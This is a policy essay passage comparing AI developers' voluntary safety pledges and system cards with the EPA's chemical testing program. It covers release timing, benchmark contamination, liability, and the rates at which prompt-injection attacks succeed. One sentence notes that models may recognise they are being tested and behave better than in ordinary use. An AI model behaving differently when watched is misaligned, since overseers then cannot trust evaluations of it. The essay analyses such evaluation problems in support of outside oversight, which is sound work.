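The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month, so the company still had a very strong model to offer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. It would be more telling if a developer withheld a model while a competitor was ahead. Outsiders also don't know how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to passing, or whether other models have passed narrowly.

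### How AI models differ from chemicals

A chemical's properties don't change, so a good study stays useful for decades, as the retest of benzene phosphinic acid showed. AI developers, however, replace their models within months. In the 75 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI added two smaller models to the card on September 22, published an update on them in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, reported on GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. A comment period as long as the chemical program's would have ended after Astra was no longer the flagship.

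This makes a late report a more serious failure in AI, since people may have moved on to the next model before the report appears. But a developer can repair a model in days, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's warning, while a chemical company can't make an existing solvent less toxic.

AI pledges are easier to monitor than the chemical industry's were because fewer companies are involved. EDF had to follow more than 400 companies and about 2,800 chemicals, while only a handful of developers make the most capable AI models, and journalists notice within days if a system card is missing. But outside testers depend on those same few developers for access, so a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

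AI tests also lack agreed pass marks comparable to the international hazard thresholds that EPA used to sort its chemicals. AI developers set their own, and the results can be hard to interpret. Astra has 99.79% resistance to prompt injection, but if each attack were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. For the previous model, the chance would be 98%. Astra is clearly better, but there is no agreed standard for whether a 19% chance is acceptable in a model that can read a user's email.

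Even experienced readers can't always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical danger, which is below "Critical". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the GPT-6.2 card, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the models deserve a "Critical" rating for biology, but says he is "not so confident that they don't."

Publishing an AI safety test can spoil it, because a developer may train its next model on the questions, even by accident. Toxicologists don't have this problem, since a fish doesn't react differently to a chemical when the test method is public. In OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, and OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material. OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's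 Chrome browser. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for a biology test. This secrecy improves the test but prevents outsiders from checking it. A developer could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and outside checking by giving the private questions to a trusted outside tester.

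Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better than they would in ordinary use.

### Could publishing results lead to lawsuits?

Wagner argued that chemical makers avoided testing partly because a bad result could help injured people sue them. Plaintiffs could use a system card in the same way. OpenAI states in its card that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company that lost money to such an attack could cite that passage as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, while OpenAI could cite the card as evidence of the precautions it took. It is unclear which argument courts would find more persuasive.

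AI developers probably have less to gain from ignorance than chemical makers did. Wagner's argument concerned diseases that appear long after exposure. Many AI harms happen quickly and leave a record, such as a log of the conversation. Developers also have to measure what their models can do to sell them, and the same tests often reveal dangerous abilities. But Wagner's argument fits best for harms that emerge slowly across millions of users, which developers have less commercial reason to look for.

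Under the chemical program, EPA agreed in 1999 to limit companies' liability for submitting old studies late. The White House and Seoul commitments gave AI developers no similar protection.

Developers have published unflattering results despite fear of lawsuits. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But outsiders can see only what companies publish, so they can't tell whether legal advice kept other results private.

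### Does the comparison mislead?

One objection to the comparison is that nearly all the gaps in the HPV Challenge were what Wagner called preventable, since toxicologists already knew how to run the missing tests. With AI, the harder problem is often working out what to test. No standard experiment can establish how a model will behave when millions of people use it for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

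AI tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt injection tests from the Astra card because recent models did so well on them. If a government had fixed a list of AI tests in 2023, the way EPA fixed its list of endpoints, developers might by now have completed every test on the list, even though the tests no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. The critic could add that chemical companies had left old products untested for decades, while leading AI developers test new models before release and have withheld at least one. On this view, the chemical program's 51% completion rate holds no useful lesson for AI.

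The critic is right about the 51%, and about the danger of copying the SIDS too literally. But the chemical program also tested how voluntary pledges work when companies interpret their own promises, reviewers can only advise, and companies that deliver late face few consequences. The AI pledges have the same weaknesses, which don't depend on how mature the science is.

Much of what is missing from AI reports is also easy to supply. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting form, asks developers to name the benchmark, scoring method, prompting setup and languages tested. Developers already have this information when they run a test. OpenAI could have said in a sentence whether it had tested GPT-5.4 Pro separately. A rule requiring developers to explain how they ran whichever tests they chose would still let them replace a test once it became too easy.
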